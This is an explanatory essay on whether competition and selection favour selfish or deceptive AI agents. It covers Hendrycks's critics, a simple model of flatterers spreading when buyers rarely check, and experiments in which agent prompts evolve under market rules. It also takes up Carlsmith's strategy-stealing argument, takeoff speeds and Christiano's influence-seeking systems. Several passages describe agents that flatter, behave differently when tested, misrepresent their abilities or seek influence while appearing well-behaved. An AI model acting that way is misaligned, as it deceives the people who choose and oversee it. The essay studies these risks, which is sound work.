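The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, asking why a paper with such extreme conclusions contains no formal model. He says Hendrycks puts the chance of doom above 80%, and asks which model supports that figure. He would build one around two facts. At least in the early days, people will keep and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. People can also give AIs contracts with incentives, as they do with employees, and stop investing in AIs that shirk. Cowen himself doesn't try to hire ruthless assistants, and he doubts many others do.

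In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar objection from evolutionary theory. They accept that AIs may meet the minimal conditions for selection, but they think Hendrycks slides from this weak sense of selection to the much stronger one found in the wild. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Wild species change mostly through small random variations that pass from parent to offspring. AI companies make large changes on purpose and borrow good ideas from competitors, so lineages mix. Most importantly, designers predict what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and they see no reason to assume that it produces selfish animals or selfish machines, even in a fiercely competitive market.

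An appendix to Hendrycks's paper replies to the breeding argument. People who choose AIs are often under pressure to choose the most competitive one, whatever they would ideally prefer, so he counts their choices as natural selection too. He also cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no special theoretical importance in biology. The other side appeals to the same philosopher, and calling the process natural or artificial selection doesn't decide the question. A better test is whether the agents that buyers copy actually serve them.

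This depends on how well buyers can check. Say that an honest agent has a usefulness of 1, and that a flatterer is really worth 1 − c but looks worth 1 − c + b to anyone who doesn't check. Buyers check a fraction v of the agents in each generation and copy agents in proportion to how useful they look. The flatterer's average score is 1 − c + b(1 − v), so flatterers spread whenever

v < 1 − c/b

If c is 0.1 and b is 0.2, buyers who check more than half of the agents will keep flatterers rare. If flattery reduces real performance by only 0.02, they need to check more than 90%. Without any checks, flatterers with c = 0.1 would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 48 generations. Meanwhile, the average score would rise and average real usefulness would fall, so a buyer looking at the scores would think the agents were improving.

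Checking is far more effective when buyers punish the flatterers they catch. If buyers drop them permanently, they need to check only about one agent in eleven in the same example. People do something similar with dogs. According to the website Human Progress, they usually put down a dog that attacks a human, or at least stop it from breeding.

But checking works only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. If an agent recognises a test as reliably as Volkswagen's software did, the effective v is zero however often buyers test it. Hendrycks cites a human parallel from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people tend to restrain themselves when they would be caught.

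Buyers may also get the agent they want and still harm everyone else. Cowen is probably right that few people want an assistant that is ruthless towards them, but a company might be happy with one that is ruthless towards its competitors or hides pollution from a regulator. Better checking by buyers doesn't help here, because the people harmed are not the ones choosing the agent. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a risky technology that developed in a competitive market, and Hendrycks cites it as a model for regulation. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, so it gives buyers, airlines and regulators the same reason to act, but a deceptive AI agent might quietly harm strangers.

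*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) at least partly answers Cowen's request for a model. It describes AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line of descendants receives. An AI's long-run success depends less on its own performance than on how good its descendants are at designing successful descendants of their own. Performance, as measured by what humans reward, need not rise, but it does reach its maximum if it has a limit and every AI has a fixed chance of producing an exact, locked copy of itself. If humans reward an AI partly for being useful and partly because it deceives them, the model produces AIs that are both useful and deceptive. So the model includes Cowen's early selection by humans and still allows the outcome Hendrycks fears.

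Harris suggests allocating computing power based on objective tests instead of human impressions. His model leaves out communication between AIs. It also doesn't let AIs change their design strategy in response to what humans do, though that ability is the one most likely to defeat a test.

Boudry takes the evolutionary worry more seriously than the more common argument that any capable AI will seek survival and resources because both help with nearly every goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls natural selection a proven source of selfish creatures and says the other argument rests on contested assumptions. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AIs could reproduce without human supervision and compete freely.

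They disagree about how near that case is. Human control over breeding can be partial, as with house cats, most of which roam and mate as they like. Müller and colleagues think partial control could make things worse. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they compare it to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, a system that blocks most unauthorised copying would leave the agents best at getting around it.

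### Experiments with populations of agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested market selection directly. They gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, for example (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged an agent one unit for every token, or piece of text, it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors, asked Claude to write a variation of its prompt, and gave the result to a new agent. A third set-up had no money, and two agents chosen at random left in each round.

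The researchers ran each version ten times:

| Rule | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per agent, first and last round | Agents replaced per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 0.74 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.99 |
| No money, random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 2 |

Agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could plan to cheat, but the prompts still changed. In the market with fines, they included instructions to work through each problem and double-check it. In the market that charged for tokens, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten runs of that market, all the final agents descended from one founder.

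Selection worked very fast. The market with fines replaced about 18 agents per run, fewer than one for each of the 20 places, and accuracy still rose by 57 points. Some of this rise may not be due to selection. Accuracy also rose by 29 points where removal was random, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. That rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out such a bias. The result for the token market is more convincing, because any such bias would have worked against selection there. Selection in that market was also incomplete, since the average agent still wrote 160 tokens in the last round and an agent breaks even at 100.

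The market that checked every answer produced accurate agents, while the one that checked none produced agents that answered quickly and wrongly. The second result also shows that selecting on an objective measure, such as a token count, can ruin the work, because Claude does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. Pilgrim and colleagues say that these fast, useless agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish ones, although no agent in the experiment pursued its own interest. The researchers didn't test for deception or let the agents communicate or trade. They used only one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot.

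Some related studies come closer to showing deception. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. However, each agent changed itself, and losing agents were not replaced. El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour also increased. In both cases the agents or their training responded to the reward, so the studies support the worry about appearances more than the claim that blind selection will produce deception.

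Other researchers have studied selection in games, where the outcome can depend heavily on the model. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), agents could give to one another, and the top half of each generation survived to advise the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o and didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. The starting mix may matter too. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) gives an example run that began with eight aggressive players, two cooperative ones and some neutral ones. Successful players replaced unsuccessful ones, and after 29 rounds of replacement only aggressive players remained. This was only one run, and a type that died out could not return.

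Selection can also be slow or never settle. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models from Google and OpenAI competed in tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, starting with two copies of each player. In one tournament, the only change by the second phase was that the random player had lost a copy and Grim, a strategy that never forgives a betrayal, had gained one. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who tend to copy the AI assistants of more successful users. In each generation, an assistant's model and its attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random. These changes keep any one kind of assistant from taking over completely, and the population fluctuates around a typical mix.

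A cheaper method is to measure how well agents do against each other and then calculate which would spread. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) starts with equal numbers of three types of agent and lets each type grow when it earns more than the population average. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a different rule, under which an agent copies another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔf))

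Here Δf is how much better the other agent is doing, and β sets how strongly success influences copying. If the two do equally well, the chance of copying is 50%, and if βΔf is 1, it is about 73%. Selection favours a newcomer taking over a population of N if its chance of doing so exceeds 1/N, the probability from luck alone. These calculations can cover any length of time, but they assume that agents keep behaving as they did when the researchers measured them.

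None of these studies tests the long-run selection Hendrycks describes, in which models, tools and owners all change while agents compete for real customers. The experiments vary prompts, attitudes or the choice among existing models, under rules the researchers set. They show that selection can change a population's behaviour quickly and in directions nobody rewarded, but not that it favours agents that hide their faults from buyers who check.

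As a next step, Pilgrim and colleagues propose a market that prices both accuracy and tokens, and their figures allow a rough prediction. A careful agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, while a hasty one writes 160 and is wrong 90% of the time. At one unit per token, the careful agent pays 283 more per round. If buyers check a fraction v of the answers and charge a fine of 500 for each mistake they find, the hasty agent expects to pay 420v more in fines. Careful agents would therefore do better only if buyers checked more than about two thirds of the answers.

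## Carlsmith: whether good values can compete once AI is aligned

Hendrycks's firms end up with bad agents partly because they can't tell what they are buying. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether owners with good values would keep up with everybody else if researchers solved that problem and every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. His idea of goodness includes consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and time to reflect on what is good. People who want to slow AI because of selection and people who want to race because of it both usually assume that competition erodes these things. If that assumption is wrong, both arguments are much weaker.

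### Humans can lose while their values survive

Carlsmith thinks machines will eventually do almost every job more efficiently than biological humans, and he expects that only severe limits on competition could keep human labour important. But he distinguishes between the worker, the values that direct the work, and what those values protect. When parents hire a guard to watch their children at night, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit even though they can't defend themselves. In today's economy one person often fills all three roles, because most people work to support themselves. With advanced AI, a person's AI could earn money and provide protection in a ruthless market, and the person could spend the proceeds on things that give no competitive advantage.

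This arrangement needs aligned AI, which may cost extra to build. For instance, good outcomes may be harder to measure than clicks, so an AI that pursues clicks may be cheaper. Researchers call this extra cost an alignment tax. Carlsmith supposes that researchers have reduced this tax to zero, and argues that a different tax could remain because of what the values themselves require. For example, an owner who refuses to let an AI lie gives up whatever lying would have earned, even if the AI obeys perfectly.

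He also sets aside negative-sum conflicts, which leave everyone worse off. Two countries might each spend 30% of their income on weapons and be no safer than if each had spent 10%, so both have a reason to agree to spend less. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because no one wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to enforce. He thinks Scott Alexander's essay on destructive competition, *Meditations on Moloch*, doesn't distinguish these conflicts clearly enough from ones in which good values are at a disadvantage.

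### How strategy-stealing works

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that good values have no such disadvantage. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as tic-tac-toe. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. An extra move never hurts in these games, so the first player would win too, and both players can't win.

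In the economic version, suppose two owners each have 50 units of wealth. One wants to fill the world with happy people and the other wants to fill it with paperclips, the usual example of a pointless goal in writing on AI risk. Both tell their AIs to reinvest everything, and both fortunes grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year. After ten years each owner has about 7,400 units. The good owner then starts paying for happy lives and has lost no ground, because the growth gap d has been zero throughout.

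An impatient good owner would do much worse. If that owner spent 5% of the fortune on happy lives every year from the start, d would be 0.05. The good owner's share of the total would fall from 50% to 38% in ten years and to less than 1% in a hundred.

Carl Shulman made the argument about space in a blog post, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading", which *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates to September 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to expand. Both would send out self-copying probes, and each probe would have to carry an AI and an enormous library of astronomy and engineering. An extra instruction to create good lives later might add a billionth to the stored data, and much less to the probe's total mass.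 Shulman guessed that it might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts over 10 billion light-years.

Shulman's result depends on the race ending. If space and its unclaimed resources were infinite, even that tiny handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals and take nearly everything. But because the universe is expanding, galaxies beyond some billions of light-years are already out of reach. Once the last reachable galaxies have owners, a patient civilisation can stop racing and use its resources for what it values.

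Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general version in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), arguing that anybody who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack, whatever they want the resources for. Animals don't reason like this, so evolution had to give them a direct appetite for food and offspring, and they pass on their values to their young very imperfectly. An AI that could plan ahead and make successors with exactly its own values would have neither limitation. Christiano therefore thought selection would favour patience over selfishness, just as patient investors end up richer than impatient ones. Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the essay most writers on AI now have in mind when they use the term.

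Patient people can also have bad values, however. One critic of Christiano's 2013 argument considers fanatics, who also care intensely about the future but want something terrible. Suppose patient people with good values begin as 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5 per unit of time, fanatics begin as 0.2% and grow at 1.8, and everybody else grows at 1.0. The good group's share rises to just over 20%, then shrinks as the fanatics take over. The critic claims only that nobody has a good reason to be confident that fanatics won't grow faster, not that they always will.

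### What breaks the result

Some spending can't wait. People who go without food for ten years won't be around to enjoy the proceeds. Suppose the good owner must spend a fixed amount K every year to keep people alive, while the rival spends nothing. In the long run this is equivalent to starting with less wealth, by an amount of

K / g

where g is the growth rate both owners share. If K is 1 unit and g is 0.5, the good owner in effect starts with 48 units instead of 50 and ends up with about 49% of the total. If g is only 0.05, the same obligation costs 20 of the 50 units and the final share is 37.5%. So a fixed duty to keep people alive is a small handicap in a fast-growing economy and a large one in a slow-growing economy. If people expect their standard of living to rise with the economy, the cost grows too, and the loss compounds as it did for the impatient owner.

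A patient owner must also defend what it has saved. Let m be the number of units of defence that one unit of attack can overcome. Against a rival of equal wealth who spends everything on attack, the owner needs to put a fraction m of its wealth into defence and can enjoy the rest. If m is 0.1, it can enjoy 90%. If m is 1, it must spend everything on defence and never has anything left for good lives, and if m is above 1, even spending everything won't save it. A small owner with 1% of the world's wealth could hold out against the other 99% combined only if the attackers had to outspend it by more than 99 to 1 to win. On Earth, there is also no equivalent of the last reachable galaxy to mark the end of the danger.

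A good agent also refuses to harm others by lying, stealing, or exploiting workers who can suffer, even though doing so may be profitable. Carlsmith adds that the evidence that free societies are competitive covers only about a century and a small sample of possible political systems. A harsher system might outperform free societies, and people who value freedom couldn't copy it without giving up what they were competing for.

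Caring about damage can be a disadvantage even for an agent with no rules against any action. One participant in the debate illustrates this with a short game. Player A values its own victory at 3, player B's victory at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and every other outcome at 0. A moves first and has three options. It can press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster, pass the button to B, who would face the same odds, or surrender. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

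B would press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, to B and passing is worth only 1.5. A can work this out. For A, pressing is worth 1.8, letting B press is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders, although it has the button first and could copy B. The proof about tic-tac-toe doesn't carry over because tic-tac-toe has no outcome that is terrible for everyone.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, raised a more practical difficulty in the discussion under the 2019 essay. He argued that an AI that defers to its owner will also defer to the owner's mistakes, and that people can't steal a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people would ask their AI to gain flexible influence they could use later and to leave them in control, rather than give it detailed orders about which business to start. The AI's own judgement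 of which resources matter would then be as good as a rival's. He accepted, though, that many people may not try to solve alignment at all, and may hand their wealth to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Agents that want only to grow

Carlsmith considers locust-like values the hardest case. Paperclip makers want resources to do something with them, but a locust-like agent wants only to expand and consume as fast as possible. He takes the locust image from the same literature as Shulman, but said after the talk that he regretted the word because it makes such beings sound like pests.

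Suppose burning half of every galaxy's resources lets an expanding civilisation reach the next one slightly sooner. If the good side faces a paperclip maker, the two can agree to burn nothing, and each gets half of the galaxies intact. A locust-like agent won't agree, because it loses nothing it values by burning galaxies. The good side can match its speed and get half of the galaxies, each half burned, which leaves it with a quarter of the original resources. Or it can refuse to burn anything and fall behind. In Carlsmith's example, burning raises speed by 1%, which would put the slower side 100 million light-years behind over a distance of 10 billion. Shulman's good civilisation lost a hundredth of a light-year over the same distance because he assumed it would also burn resources wherever doing so made a noticeable difference.

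Carlsmith concedes that he was free to choose the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems, and that real competition may never produce it. An audience member pointed out that no full locusts exist today. Carlsmith answered that the pressure still runs in that direction, since an agent that begins to value growth for its own sake may gain on one that treats growth as a means.

He also doubts that a world of locust-like agents would be worthless. They would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure. They might cooperate, but he doesn't expect them to be kind to the weak, and they would probably keep fighting wars. He thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, so nobody should simply let it happen.

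Carlsmith concludes that the best futures require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop agents like these from arising or becoming powerful. But this control also worries him, and he compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The controllers might be tyrants or simply incompetent, and a society that suppressed every potential rival might stop learning.

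A commenter on the published transcript replied that locusts are less dangerous than Carlsmith suggests. The commenter put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%, because objects in space are far apart and take a lot of energy to reach quickly. Whoever gets to a star system first could therefore protect it with a small fraction of its resources. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter acknowledged a major counterargument, that the most efficient structures may be huge and unable to dodge, and a civilisation that wanted to be safe would have to do without them.

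The estimate assigns a total loss to the 20% of cases in which attack wins and no loss to the rest. But defence protects only what a civilisation has already reached. If locusts reached most of the galaxies first by burning resources for speed, they would keep them even if conquest were impossible. The same commenter separately guessed a 40% chance that some agents could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy everything it reached. If that is possible, even a tiny group might ruin the future, and defending one's own stars would help little.

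Even 20% would be an enormous loss, but the figure limits how much risk is worth taking to prevent it. If a global authority could remove the locust problem completely but had more than a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny that destroyed everything of value, then on these numbers it would be better not to create it.

### Whether values and competition come apart

Strategy-stealing would be much easier if people didn't have to compete themselves. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano proposed that two rivals let their AIs earn money and keep them safe while the rivals take as long as they like to decide what they really want. They could then use the resources for whatever they decide. This is less ambitious than stopping competition altogether, which would mean halting any economic development that might give one side an advantage later.

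Christiano saw several ways this could go wrong. Alice and Bob need to talk with each other to think well, but talking also lets each manipulate the other, which gives both a reason to become smarter faster. If the AIs compete quickly while the humans talk slowly, one side may be far richer before Alice and Bob agree on anything. They would have done better to promise each other fair treatment before either knew who would win.

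Competition may also correct mistakes. A community with absurd beliefs normally loses ground to better-informed ones, but if its AIs protected its wealth, it could waste a fortune indefinitely. In the comments, Christiano distinguished a mild version of this worry, in which a few groups go wrong and competition weeds them out, from a severe one, in which almost everybody goes wrong and there is no progress without selection. He said there was little empirical support for permanent decline on the scale of the severe version. This is reasonable, but few societies have stayed rich and safe for centuries without competitors, so there is little evidence either way.

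The main argument against decoupling is that a careful agent has to check that each new version of itself will share its values, while a reckless one can skip the check. If checking uses 5% of a lineage's resources in every generation, a careful lineage that starts with half of the total would have less than 1% after 100 generations. The reckless agent's values wouldn't survive either, because its successors would drift away from them. The eventual winners would be agents that care little about what their successors value. The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values*, similarly expects that evolved descendants, biological or artificial, will come to directly value having more descendants.

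An essay that develops the successor argument puts the chance that competition keeps shaping values indefinitely at 30% or more. It notes that the most powerful human societies are not the ones that try hardest to make everybody think alike, so some flexibility about values seems to be an advantage. On the other side, AIs can copy themselves exactly and may be able to inspect one another's minds, which parents have never been able to do with children. Much depends on how the overhead of checking successors' values changes. If it stays at 5%, the lineage that checks disappears, but if one thorough check can cover a million generations of identical copies, the overhead is negligible. Agents that keep redesigning themselves are more likely to need repeated checks.

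Continued competition might even be good for values. Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, points out that human kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved under severe competition, because groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't. He also doubts that one kind of agent would replace all the others. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has displaced the rest, and when one becomes common, its rivals gain by specialising against it. Bostrom feared that competition would leave no room for anything except work, but Millidge thinks that freedom from competition mostly produces random drift rather than the things we value.

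He expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, opportunities for trade, ways to communicate, and a memory of who has cheated. They must also lack the computing power to work out the best moment for every betrayal, because rules such as "don't steal" are shortcuts for agents that can't calculate this. AIs might not meet several of these conditions. One might be far stronger than the rest, two might merge instead of trading, or all of them might be clever enough to do without rules. Even if the conditions hold among AIs, they may not hold between AIs and humans, a point Hendrycks makes about reciprocity. Millidge's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect AI civilisation to have some value than to expect it to look after us.

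### What this means for speed

Carlsmith gives no advice in the talk about how fast to develop AI, but his question matters to both sides. If strategy-stealing holds, each set of values keeps roughly the share of resources it starts with, and a multipolar world is tolerable. The argument for racing to end competition then loses its main reason, and racing would achieve little to justify the risks of hurried alignment and of a winner with unlimited power. The argument for delay is also weaker, because governments wouldn't need years to build institutions that protect restrained agents if restraint didn't disadvantage those agents in the long run.

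Under strategy-stealing, there would still be a reason to delay, though a different one, because unaligned AIs would also keep their share of resources. Suppose they controlled 10% of all resources when competition between AIs replaced competition between people, and two more years of research would have cut that to 2%. The difference would last, so the two years would secure another 8% of the future's resources for good values. Permanent shares would also give every country a reason to hurry and grab a larger share early, but that reason comes from ordinary rivalry and has nothing to do with escaping selection.

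If strategy-stealing fails, the arguments for pausing and for accelerating both become stronger. Suppose careful owners hold 60% of the world's resources and their restraint gives everyone else a growth advantage of 0.1 a year. The two sides would be level after about four years, or after about ten months if the advantage were 0.5 a year. Governments would have to agree on a common rule, or the careful side would have to impose one, within that time.

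Whether the argument for pausing or the one for accelerating gains more depends on why strategy-stealing fails. If attack is stronger than defence, whoever strikes first has a large advantage. This is the strongest argument for speed, but also a strong reason to reach an agreement before anyone has the weapons, since afterwards each side will be afraid to wait. If restraint only slows growth, a shared rule solves the problem, and a careful developer who drops its own restraints to race gives up what it wanted to protect. If the problem is that keeping people alive takes a fixed amount of resources, a slowdown that cut everyone's growth from 0.5 to 0.05 would make that burden ten times as heavy relative to growth.

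The essay on successors recommends delay, partly to give people time to design AIs whose flourishing they would welcome even if the AIs' values later drifted. It also warns that those who wait too long will fall behind competitors or stagnate.

The possibility of locust-like agents in space is a weaker reason to decide anything about AI training now. Governments could address it directly, without slowing AI research, by regulating who may launch self-copying probes. The rules would have to be in place before the first launch, because nobody could call the probes back and anyone who stopped to reflect would fall behind those who had already left.

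## OpenAI's preference for a gradual takeoff, and the rivals it leaves standing

If competition wears away good values, it matters how long rivals go on competing, which depends partly on the speed of the takeoff. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines, meaning that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives soon, and a slow takeoff from there to more powerful systems. He defined AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

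### Soon, but slowly

Altman wanted a slow takeoff mainly for the feedback. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI wanted to release a series of gradually stronger systems and correct its mistakes while the stakes were low. A gradual transition would also give people time to adapt the economy and pass regulations. Altman thought this might justify slowing down even if technical alignment didn't require it.

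The preference for short timelines had more to do with hardware. Suppose one AGI needs 10,000 chips to run. If researchers learn to build it when the world has a million suitable chips, they can run at most 100 copies. If they learn ten years later, when there are 100 million chips, they can run 10,000 copies straight away, and the takeoff will be much more abrupt. Researchers call this spare capacity a compute overhang. The risk of an overhang is also an objection to pausing, because a pause in training that left the chip factories running would create one for whoever resumed first. The objection is weaker if the pause covers chips too, or if manufacturers make fewer of them once their biggest customers stop training new models.

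Altman also thought short timelines would make coordination easier. He didn't explain why, but he noted that AGI would need so much computing power that the world would know who was building it. One commenter on a copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond* at the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, accepted that short timelines could help, but only if companies used the time to coordinate. The commenter thought OpenAI had massively accelerated the race by releasing ChatGPT. Scott Alexander was also wary of promises to be careful later. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

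A slow takeoff in this sense could still be quick by government standards. Altman expected the final stages to go fast even if the early ones didn't. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and at most another year to become significantly superhuman.

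OpenAI still expects gradual progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes a later blog post in which the company said it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single moment and wanted to learn about safety from today's systems. In 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published goals for what they call the company's third phase. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that they reaffirmed their commitment to AGI on condition that it benefits everyone. The company's requests to others have changed more. In 2023 Altman said that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power, but OpenAI's leaders now ask for limits on superintelligence.

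### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Gradual progress gives people time to correct mistakes, but it also gives competitors time to catch up. If each improvement is small and the next is months away, competitors can see what worked, hire the people who did it and copy it. Several companies or countries will still be close in capability when AI becomes very powerful, which long competition requires.

When OpenAI was founded, Altman and his co-chair, Elon Musk, wanted to share their AI with everybody, so that many good AIs could restrain the occasional bad one. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander replied by imagining a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first, saves time by skipping the tests and so wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might have if the best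 researchers joined him. If he publishes his designs, he loses that head start, and the most careless developer in the world determines how fast AI advances.

The number of competitors matters as well as the distance between them. Suppose each team that could build a dangerous AI has an independent 20% chance of skipping the tests. With two such teams, the chance that at least one skips them is 36%. With ten, it is 89%.

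Alexander accepted that openness would help if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. There would then be many AIs of similar ability, and the main worry would be who owned them. But in a very fast takeoff, an AI that was as clever as a cow on 1 January might be building a ring around the sun by February. Everyone could have an AI of their own only briefly before nobody controlled any of them. He thought a monopoly on AI was a much smaller danger than losing control of it, and pointed out that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

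This argument rests on ordinary rivalry, since Dr. Amoral needs to win only once and can do harm without anything being copied or inherited. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar point in a message that Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog. Sutskever wrote that if a fast takeoff was possible and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. By 2023 OpenAI had concluded that its original plan to release everything was wrong.

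Alexander has since become less worried about openness. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he explains that he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't turn it into a better one. He estimates that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is about six months behind the best closed models, as has been roughly the case for several years. If the closed models were aligned, they would have those six months to warn people and help them prepare.

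### What a lead is worth

How much protection a lead gives depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every T months, a developer who is L months ahead has an AI that is better by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A developer with a four-month lead has twice its rival's capability if capability doubles every four months, 16 times if it doubles every month, and 256 times if it doubles every half month. So a lead that does little more than win customers in a gradual takeoff could be overwhelming in a fast one.

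Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a fairly gradual takeoff could have a single winner. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, which companies sometimes have. He put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

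He says a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, but this is too high, because half a year at 10 to 100 times the speed is only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would therefore meet his 30-year test only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) compares two developers to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If both keep all their discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

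If public discoveries speed everyone up until capability doubles every month instead of every four, a leader that keeps its four-month lead is 16 times as capable as its rivals. If the lead shrinks in proportion, to one month, the leader is still only twice as capable. The larger multiples therefore apply to a leader that makes much of the progress itself and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

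Measurements from 2026 are closer to the gradual case. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, the UK AI Security Institute reported a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of cyber tasks that AIs complete 80% of the time. Over Alexander's six-month gap, task length would grow by a factor of about 4 at the first rate and about 2.7 at the second.

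Neither factor measures power, because an AI that can manage tasks four times as long doesn't make its owner four times as rich or as strong in war. METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached. The six-month gap is between open and closed models. The gap between the two leading companies may be much shorter, or longer than it looks from outside if one of them has a strong unreleased model. A rate measured while people do most of the research may not last once AIs do it.

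### When good behaviour is the winning strategy

Feedback, the main benefit OpenAI expected from a slow takeoff, works only if mistakes are visible. In the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), the dangerous systems are the ones that behave well. (Christiano later reviewed a draft of OpenAI's statement.)

He begins with patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as corrupt bureaucrats or companies obsessed with growth. They can dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. AI training might create more of them, because it tries a vast number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a strong reason to score well, since people give more responsibility to systems that do.

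Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They may be common, because many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence and only a narrow range of goals match what its developers intended. But training changes successful systems a little at a time, and it might produce one with roughly the right goals before any system was sophisticated enough to score well by pretending to have them. Overall, he thinks it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

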